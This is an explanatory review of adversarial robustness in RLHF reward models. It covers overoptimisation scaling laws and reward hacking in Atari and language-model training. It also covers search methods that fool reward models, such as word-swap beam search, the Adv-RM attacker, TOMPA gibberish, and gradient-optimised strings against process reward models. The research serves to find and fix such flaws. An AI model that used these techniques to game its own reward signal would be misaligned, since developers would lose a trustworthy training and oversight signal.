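# Adversarial robustness of learned reward models and defences that act on their internal representations

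## What a reward model is and why the policy acts as its adversary

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the response. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a language model that continues text into one that follows instructions. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second network, the policy, learns to write responses that score well.

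Reward models are used because human judgement is slow and hard to put into a formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued for separating what an AI system should achieve from how it achieves it. Reinforcement learning needs so many trials that no person could judge each one, but a person can judge enough of them to train a network that scores the rest. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls this network a proxy, and says that maximising its score also fulfils the designer's intention if the proxy matches what the designer meant.

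A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's score by any available means, including exploiting those mistakes. Earning reward this way instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking. A reward model is adversarially robust to the extent that a search for undeserved high scores fails.

### From comparisons to a score

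Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the usual procedure. A developer starts with a policy that has already learned from example responses. For each prompt $x$ it writes two responses, and an annotator marks the better one. To turn these verdicts into scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that response $A$ beats response $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

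$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)}$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the annotator's choice.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists the answers that one small reward model favoured for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The model gave 0.23 to "A sponge" and 0.90 to an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The gap is 0.66, so the formula gives a 66 percent chance that people prefer the tornado. If an annotator picks the sponge, the loss is $-\log 0.34$, about 1.08, and the next update moves the two scores towards the right order. If the annotator picks the tornado instead, the loss is 0.42 and the update is about half as strong.

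Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a single score means little on its own. Gao and colleagues had to recentre their reward models, so that the starting policy's average score was zero, before they could compare them. The loss also constrains scores only for the kinds of text that annotators saw. Scores for very different text depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

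Most of the network is an ordinary language model. Gao and colleagues took models from the GPT-3 family and added a layer with one output, the reward head. In the usual linear form the score is

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state, the vector of activations that the network computes from prompt and response, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The gap between two responses is then $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$. So a bad response outscores a good one exactly when its hidden state lies further along the direction $w$. Either the body of the network has placed the bad response badly, or the head reads a direction that mixes quality with something else, such as length.

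### What the policy optimises

With the reward model in place, the developer trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is its starting point and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$, the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, over the policy's own responses, and is measured in nats. In practice the training code subtracts $\lambda$ times this log ratio from the score of every response. Wolf and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001, a very light penalty.

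*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the riddle, the mistaken gap of 0.66 roughly doubles the odds of the tornado against the sponge when $\lambda = 1$, and multiplies them by about 760 when $\lambda = 0.1$. A weak penalty therefore lets a modest error in the reward model make the wrong response nearly certain, while a strong penalty discourages both good and bad departures from the starting policy.

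Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it doesn't train the policy. It samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

### What counts as an adversarial output

Let $r$ be the reward model under test and $r^*$ the gold reward, a trusted measure of quality such as human judgement or a much stronger reward model. Response $A$ is an adversarial output, relative to response $B$, when

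$$r(x,A) > r(x,B) \quad \text{and} \quad r^*(x,A) < r^*(x,B)$$

The tornado answer qualifies. Its gold reward in that experiment was $-0.34$, compared with $0.48$ for the sponge. Any imperfect reward model puts some pairs in the wrong order, but most of these errors do no harm because nothing leads the policy to them. They matter when the search finds them, as it did when best-of-$n$ returned the sponge from 10 candidates but the tornado from 100.

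Early research on adversarial robustness focused on image classifiers, where the attacker's task is much narrower. The attacker takes a picture $x$ with a known label and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier answer wrongly, where $\delta$ must lie within the norm ball $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the picture looks the same to a person and its correct label stays the same. Even this restricted problem is hard. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), noted that one leading defence classified 74 percent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 43 percent when an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. FAR.AI knew of no effective defence against attacks without such a limit, except in toy settings.

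A reward model faces an unrestricted attack, because the policy can write any text of any length. An unfamiliar response can't inherit a label from a familiar one, so someone has to measure its quality separately. The KL penalty limits how much the probabilities of responses change, not how different the responses are, so it is not equivalent to a norm ball. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a small, targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. An image attack produces one altered picture, whereas training gets new scores at each of many steps and stores what it finds in the policy's weights. A policy that has found a flaw can therefore exploit it on prompts it has never seen.

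The policy can act as an adversary without intending to. FAR.AI observed that the "adversary" may just be stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Gao and colleagues thought the policies of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their measurements might not extrapolate to policies that can.

### The overoptimisation curves

Those measurements became the reference point for the field. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they kept a tenth for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward, which is the score from the 6-billion-parameter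 model.

The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and fell, while the small model's own score went on climbing. The falling stage is overoptimisation. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\beta$ halves while $\alpha$ stays put, best-of-$n$ can spend four times as much KL before the gold reward turns down. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real test: they chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it went on to predict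 the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to responses that drift away from the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Independent random noise in the score would not by itself cause the fall. If the score were true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, selecting for a high score would select partly for noise. The gold reward would then rise more slowly than the score, by the factor $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, but it would still rise.

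As the reward model's parameter count grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, which the paper interprets as a gain in robustness, while for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) summarises the finding similarly: bigger reward models and more data reduce overoptimisation. The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold reward, although four times as much new data helped considerably. A policy of 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one of 1.2 billion.

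In this set-up, the KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold reward available at a given distance from the initial policy. This result may depend on training settings.

The curves measure the distance between two networks, and the larger one, which supplies the gold reward, also makes mistakes. In the riddle example, best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge answer, a ranking most people would disagree with. This caution also applies to later experiments, because nearly all of them use a gold reward in the same way.

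Still, this pattern also occurs in real training runs. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps rising, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The resulting models typically give wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

### Earlier cases in Atari and simulated control

Learned rewards failed in this way before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short clips. When they gathered all the feedback at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues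 concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues isolated the cause more cleanly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine games with a Bradley–Terry loss over pairs of clips. In most runs, a program that knew the true game score supplied the labels, up to 6,800 per run. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model did not help significantly in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed.

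So the same reward model could guide one agent to success and mislead the next. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found such failures in small grid-like problems and in continuous control, with severity varying by the reward model's design and the mix of training data. Their paper, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, recommended testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reported better results from a test of this kind. Reward functions corrected with feedback still trained near-optimal policies from new random seeds in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the correction had used. When a developer downloads a finished reward model and trains a new policy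 on it, that policy is in the position of Ibarz's second agent, so good results from the original run offer limited reassurance.

### How much fresh feedback it takes

FAR.AI built a general argument on cases like these. Many plans for making AI systems safe rely on a helper system that oversees the main one. Training does little to directly push the main system to exploit a helper that only inspects the finished system, but it rewards exploiting a helper that supplies the training signal, as a reward model does. FAR.AI therefore rated the risk of exploitation high for RLHF and low to medium for auditing tools, and labelled these ratings subjective.

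The second premise is that the helper will have weak points. FAR.AI's best evidence for this came from Go. Its researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the opponent beat KataGo in 97 percent of games. KataGo's superhuman average play did not make it robust in the worst case. A reward model differs from a Go program, but it would be odd to expect it to be more robust when nobody trained it against an opponent.

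The natural reply is that people can keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When annotators kept labelling during training, they soon saw new exploits in the clips and marked them as bad, and the reward model learned to score them low. Ibarz and colleagues compared this to adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs built to fool it. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes until the next batch of labels arrives, and poor robustness just means that the process needs more labels.

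FAR.AI accepted that human correction helps, but thought there was a significant risk that the policy would exploit the reward model faster than people could respond. The policy might also learn to fool the people giving feedback, in which case their new feedback would reinforce the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of repeated rounds. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances $d$ add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. Four rounds gain $1.39\,\beta d$ over one round, and four more add only $0.69\,\beta d$.

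Wolf and colleagues later ran the experiment with small models, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters as the gold reward. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the start fell to negative gold scores. After four rounds, their scores stayed positive. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each time worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Gains levelled off after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design, so the results give the reply decent but limited support.

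The most precise statement about quantity comes from Aouad and colleagues. Suppose that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ random draws then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, so at best it identifies the winner among those, and a KL budget of $K$ sets a similar ceiling of its own. Together these give

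$$\text{gain over the starting policy} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. They also constructed cases that reach the same order of growth. The practical reading is that each further nat of usable optimisation requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

Their experiments agree with the bound. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward of their smallest reward model followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to $M$. (Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990.)

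This makes the sceptics' worry concrete, since the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the amount of optimisation they support. It does not settle the dispute, because the theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the experiments used comparisons gathered beforehand. Online feedback instead collects labels on the policy's latest outputs. Aouad and colleagues leave this adaptive case open, and the reply to the sceptics depends on it.

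Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. They have the same problem, because the errors move into the policy's own implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

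Both sides can therefore agree that a hardened reward model is useful because it lets the policy train further before people have to label again. How much that matters depends on the price of labels and on how far the developer wants to train the policy.

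## How to find outputs that fool a reward model

Ordinary training reveals only the reward model errors that the policy exploits, and only after it has started exploiting them. Researchers therefore also search for adversarial outputs directly. Their methods differ in how far the text may stray from a normal response, whether they require the reward model's weights or only its scores, and what counts as success. An attack success rate means little without the success criterion, because the same percentage can describe responses that people find clearly worse or responses whose scores merely went up.

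### Local edits and inserted sentences

The most confined searches make small, successive changes to an existing response. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran several of these searches against a 3-billion-parameter reward model they had built on Meta's open language model Llama 3.2. They took their test cases from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that for most prompts provides one good response (chosen) and three worse ones (rejected). They kept 100 prompts for which the reward model initially ranked the responses correctly. The attack edits a rejected response and succeeds when the edited version outscores the chosen one.

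They generated the edits in three ways. Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words. Masked-language-model swaps blank out a word and let a separate language model suggest others that fit the gap, which keeps the text fairly readable. Both need only the reward model's scores. HotFlip swaps also use its gradient, so they require the weights. Each token (a word or piece of a word) enters the network as a vector, its embedding. Replacing the token at position $i$, with embedding $e_i$, by a token with embedding $e_v$ changes the score by roughly

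$$\Delta r \approx (e_v - e_i)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} r$$

One gradient calculation therefore ranks every possible replacement at every position.

A beam search applies all of these edits. At each step it holds 16 versions of the response, makes 16 edited variants of each, scores all 256 and keeps the best 16. It stops when it succeeds or after 512 steps, so it can score up to about 131,000 variants of one response.

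The attacks nearly always fooled the undefended reward model. Rudimentary edits succeeded on 93.3 percent of the rejected responses and took 98 steps on average, HotFlip swaps succeeded on 95.3 percent and took 94, and masked-language-model swaps succeeded on 99.3 percent and took 49. These averages count each failure as 512 steps. Masked-language-model swaps also produced the most readable text. Access to the gradient hardly helped, so keeping the reward model's weights secret would not have protected it.

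These figures assume that the edited response is still worse than the chosen one. The procedure does not reassess quality after the edits, and one published example casts doubt on this assumption. The prompt asks for a guide to building a racial slur generator, and the rejected response complies. After 195 word swaps in the closing steps, those steps mention making the generator almost useless and include a warning that producing racist content is illegal. The earlier harmful instructions remain, so the response should still have scored below a plain refusal. But the edits brought it somewhat closer to a refusal, so part of the rise in score may have been justified.

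Tamber and colleagues also tried sentence injection, which inserts an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages into the chosen response. They counted any rise in score as a success. The added sentence should lower the score, so a rise is an error, but a milder one than ranking a bad response above a good one. The attack succeeded in 2.33 percent of attempts, compared with 21 to 31 percent against models that rank search results.

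The 2.33 percent success rate is for sentences picked at random, without any search. If each attempt independently had a 2.33 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would succeed at least once about nine times in ten. The successes probably cluster in certain responses, which would make the attacker's chance lower than nine in ten, but the attack is still stronger than the average success rate indicates.

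### Steering a response as it is written

Editing an existing response produces only text close to it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search that writes new responses, guided by the reward model. A base policy proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks the token that pushes the expected score in the wrong direction while keeping the text probable under the base policy. A weight balances these two aims, since optimising for the score alone may produce incoherent text. The search needs scores for possible continuations and the base policy's probabilities, but no gradient from the reward model.

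The search also looks for both underrated and overrated responses, by steering the kind people prefer towards low scores and the kind they reject towards high scores. Most attacks look only for overrated responses, but underrated ones also do damage because a policy learns to avoid them. The method's weakness is that its labels can be wrong. A response counts as good because it came from a policy that usually writes good ones, but steering can change the response's quality as well as its score.

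### Training a policy to attack

A trained attacker has even more freedom, because it can learn over many attempts which kinds of response score highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built such an attacker in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* and called the method Adv-RM. They also tried training an ordinary policy against the reward model for three times the training length that gives the best results. That policy made a poor attacker because many of its responses were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. An attacker needs some way to tell whether a high score comes from a good response or from an error by the reward model.

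Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this. Let $r_1$ be the score from the target and $r_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \gamma\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average target score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 2 on the target and 1 on the second model earns $-8$, while one that scores 0.5 and $-2$ earns 20.5. So the attacker mostly looks for responses that the target rates as slightly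 better than average and the second model rates as terrible.

A filter then keeps only responses that beat the threshold and whose value of $r_1 - \gamma r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. If those values are normally distributed, about one in forty of the starting policy's responses would pass the second test by chance.

Disagreement between the two models predicts quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold reward was $-0.05$ on ordinary responses and $-0.70$ on the attacker's responses.

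Bukharin and colleagues first ran the attack in a synthetic setting modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They counted an attack as successful only if the response scored above average on the target reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold reward. Adv-RM succeeded on 93 percent of training prompts and every test prompt, while the over-trained policy succeeded on 1 to 3 percent. Two older attacks designed for text classifiers, one that swaps in synonyms and one that rewrites the style, never succeeded.

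In this setting, the target and the second model had learned from the same comparisons in a different order. If the data alone had caused the flaws, both models would have shared them and the attack would have found nothing, so some of the flaws must have arisen by chance in a single training run.

Word swaps failed here but almost always worked for Tamber and colleagues, largely because the criterion for success was different. A synonym attack starts from an ordinary response and preserves its meaning, so the gold reward is unlikely to fall. Tamber's search started from a response already labelled as worse and could make hundreds of edits, and it counted as successful without evidence that the result was bad.

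Adv-RM's success rate on the training prompts fell from 93 percent to 73 percent without the filter, to 16 percent with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold. Equal weights presumably let the attacker get a high reward for responses that both models scored well, but to different degrees. Without a threshold, the attacker can get a high reward for text that the second model scores very low, whether or not the target model scores it highly.

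The attack also worked on three reward models that ranked near the top of the original RewardBench. For these models, Bukharin and colleagues used the plain definition of an adversarial output, with a judge's verdict as the gold reward. They compared verdicts from people who did not know which method had produced each response, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 405B.

| Target | Flaw that the attack exposed | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
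|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to the human judges, synonym swaps and the over-trained policy succeeded in only 13 to 24 percent of cases on the same three targets.

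The model judges mostly gave lower figures than people did, and on the 70-billion-parameter target their figures differed by 47 points. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the rule that a model judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation, so an undecided verdict counted against the attack. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses fool the model judges as well. That would fit the 24 percent figure, because the judge and the target both come from the Llama family and may fail to detect the same buried gibberish. Anyone who uses a language model as the gold reward should at least pick one from a different family than the reward model under test.

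The same 70-billion-parameter model was also the gold reward in the synthetic tests and the second model in the attacks on the other two targets. Those searches were therefore unlikely to find responses with gibberish in the middle, even if the targets had that flaw too.

Each target model had its own flaw, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues saw some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found similar variation with a much simpler search, which ranked tokens by their scores as one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The rankings differed starkly across ten reward models, even between models from the same developer. Responses that fooled one reward model are therefore a weak test of another, and developers have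 to run the search on each model whose flaws they want to find. For Adv-RM, this takes about 190 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, as much as an ordinary policy training run in the same set-up.

### Leaving natural language

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a language model, and most of its output still reads as language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA). The attacking policy writes a response, a fixed table replaces its tokens with others, and the reward model scores the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise that score, with no KL penalty. Without the token replacement, a language model would almost never produce gibberish, so training would have no such outputs to reinforce.

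TOMPA needs only the target reward model's scores, without its weights or gradients or a second reward model. An attack succeeds when a response outscores the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt. This criterion doesn't measure quality, but doing so is hardly necessary because the responses are so clearly bad. For example, when asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker returned repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages.

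The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real users, then had it write eight responses to each of 100 prompts from a different collection. GPT-5's answers scored 17.48 on average. The gibberish averaged 33.64 and outscored GPT-5's answer 97.6 percent of the time when the table replaced each of one model's tokens with the token that has the same number in another model's vocabulary. It averaged 43.78, and all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answers, when the table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary.

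Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 26 points implies a chance of about one in 260 billion that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer. The reward model ranks the two answers incorrectly, with almost no uncertainty.

The reward model gives nearly all gibberish low scores, but training found the rare patterns that score well. As a control, random sequences of 2,048 tokens scored $-3.42$ on average and never beat GPT-5. As a second control, the shuffled responses scored $-18.15$ before any training, and only about 1 percent of them won. These results show that the reward model does not simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. The patterns found in training also worked on prompts that the attacker had never seen, so they exploit something general in the reward model.

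Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the first version of the attack at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. At every length up to 1,792 tokens, the average score was below that of GPT-5's answers. It then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to above 30 at the full 2,048. They read this as a sign that the pattern must reach a certain length to work. But cutting a response short also removes its ending, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of length from the effect of the ending. The last few tokens may account for much of the score, since reward models of this type usually compute it from the hidden state at the end of the text.

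The attack also worked on a related reward model built on Qwen3 instead of Llama. GPT-5's answers averaged 8.12 on this model's scale, while the two versions of the attack averaged 16.86 and 14.81 and won 97.9 and 92.9 percent of the time. Random sequences averaged $-7.94$ and won 1 percent of the time. The result shows that the problem isn't limited to Llama, but it is weaker evidence about reward models trained on other data, because both targets come from the same developer and series.

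An ordinary policy starts from fluent language and would practically never sample a long string of gibberish like this, which gives the reward model some protection. The KL penalty may add very little. Suppose the starting policy gives each of 2,048 gibberish tokens the same probability as a uniform random draw from a vocabulary of 128,000. If the trained policy always produces that response, the log ratio is about 24,000 nats. With the light KL coefficient of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the penalty is 2.4 points, against a reward gain of 26. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 240 points and outweigh the gain. This rough estimate suggests that a light penalty would not steer a policy away from these patterns if it ever sampled them.

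### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the final response. Developers use such models mainly for mathematics, hoping to catch a wrong step inside a convincing solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) put models from two developers under increasing pressure, first with prepared edits, then with tokens optimised by gradient, and finally with full training runs.

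Tiwari and colleagues converted step scores into a reward between 0 and 1 differently for each developer's models. Skywork's models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the reward is the last step's score. The model from Alibaba's Qwen team looks for the first error, so the reward is the lowest step score.

The prepared edits require no access to the reward model. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite thousands of solutions and measured how the reward changed. Edits that kept the mathematics intact, such as rephrasing or adding words, moved the average reward by no more than 0.04, as a developer would want. Edits that broke the logic should have lowered the reward sharply, but often didn't. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average reward by 0.78 for the Qwen model but by only 0.15 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the question altogether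 lowered it by just 0.07 and 0.20, respectively.

The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are harder to use. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork reliably detects the mismatch and Qwen largely misses it, but the summary statistics show a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

Tiwari and colleagues next used gradients, which require access to the model's weights, to find a string of up to 100 tokens that raises the reward of flawed solutions. They optimised the string on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, and tested it on eight more from 2025. On Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the string raised the average reward from 0.24 to 0.95 on the 2024 solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the 2025 solutions. The strings typically consisted of words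 such as "Therefore" and "Thus" and bits of formatting. The reward from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model rose much less, from 0.29 to 0.35 at best.

On the Qwen model, the reward fell from 0.66 to 0.44 during an attack meant to raise it. This drop is mainly evidence that the attack's search method works poorly on this model. Tiwari and colleagues instead conclude that the model resists this kind of optimisation, and suggest that taking the lowest step score makes it hard to inflate the total.

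Tiwari and colleagues trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve the 2024 problems, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. This method needs only the reward model's scores, and the criterion for fooling it is the gap between the reward and the share of correct answers. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy dropped to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model checks for errors, and it gave this sentence the maximum score because the sentence contains none.

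Against Skywork's smaller model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent for both runs, but its detailed results describe only the Qwen run as passing 0.9. The low accuracy is partly due to the policy, since a model of this size can rarely solve AIME problems and gave the reward models little correct reasoning to reward. The reward models should still have given its wrong answers low scores.

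Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the Skywork policy's solutions to the 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the policy had learned. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. By this measure, 43 percent of the gain from training came from style. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much correct mathematics either.

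The rephrasing result also shows that the prepared edits can be misleading. In the first stage, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. Here it lowered the smaller model's score by 0.17. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the models differ in size. Still, style can have little effect on a reward model's scores for ordinary solutions but greatly raise its scores for solutions that a policy has optimised.

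### What a search can reveal, and what leaderboard rank leaves out

A successful attack proves that the reward model overrates a particular response, which the developer can add to the next round of training data. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. The Qwen process reward model, for example, withstood the token search but then gave an empty sentence the maximum score. A small search can also make a fragile model look robust.

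Local edits show how easily small changes to existing responses can distort the score, and they allow a fair comparison between reward models because the starting texts are the same for each. But a policy in training doesn't edit rejected responses, so local edits are weak evidence of which flaws it would find. Adv-RM comes closer because its responses are mostly readable and come from a policy, but it misses errors that both reward models share. If both overrate long answers, for example, they don't disagree about length, so the attack doesn't find that error. TOMPA can find shared errors, but it searches text that an ordinary policy is unlikely to produce.

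A full training run is the most realistic way to search for outputs that fool a reward model. It requires an independent measure of quality, which is easy to get in mathematics but hard to get for open-ended writing. It also tests the reward model only on outputs that one policy reaches, so it can miss errors that another policy would find. For example, Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models misled one agent after they had successfully guided another.

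Leaderboards such as RewardBench 2 measure how well a reward model ranks ordinary text, not how well it withstands a search for outputs that fool it. On RewardBench 2, a reward model mostly has to pick the one good response out of four, across 1,865 prompts, and none of those responses came from a search aimed at the model under test. The score is still useful, since Malik and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with results in best-of-$n$ sampling. They also warned that the top scorer may not produce a good policy in RLHF, where performance can drop badly if the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

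A reward model's rank predicts its robustness poorly. The model that TOMPA beat 800 times out of 800 ranked first, scoring 84.1 percent. Its sibling with 3 billion parameters scored 74.7 percent, yet Tamber and colleagues found the smaller model harder to fool with every attack they tried. Rudimentary edits succeeded on 57 percent of responses for the smaller model and 84 percent for the larger, HotFlip swaps on 68 and 88 percent, and masked-language-model swaps on 90 and 94 percent. Injected sentences raised the score in 0.56 and 2.01 percent of attempts, respectively. Smaller models aren't reliably more robust, since a third sibling with 1 billion parameters did about as badly as the largest under edits. All three learned from 26 million comparisons, so a very large dataset did not solve the problem.

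Known exploits fool leading reward models, even without a search for new ones. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on repairing reward models by editing the reward head, tested eight open models on a fixed set of pairs, each with one sound response and one that uses a familiar trick. The models preferred the sound response in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average, and each had at least one weak category. On responses stripped of their hedges, one model chose correctly 21 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than models less than half its size.

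A developer can use a leaderboard to rule out reward models that rank ordinary responses badly. To choose among the rest, the developer needs to attack each one, preferably in more than one way, because a reward model that withstands edited responses may still fail against a policy trained against it.

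## Retraining the reward model on outputs that fooled it

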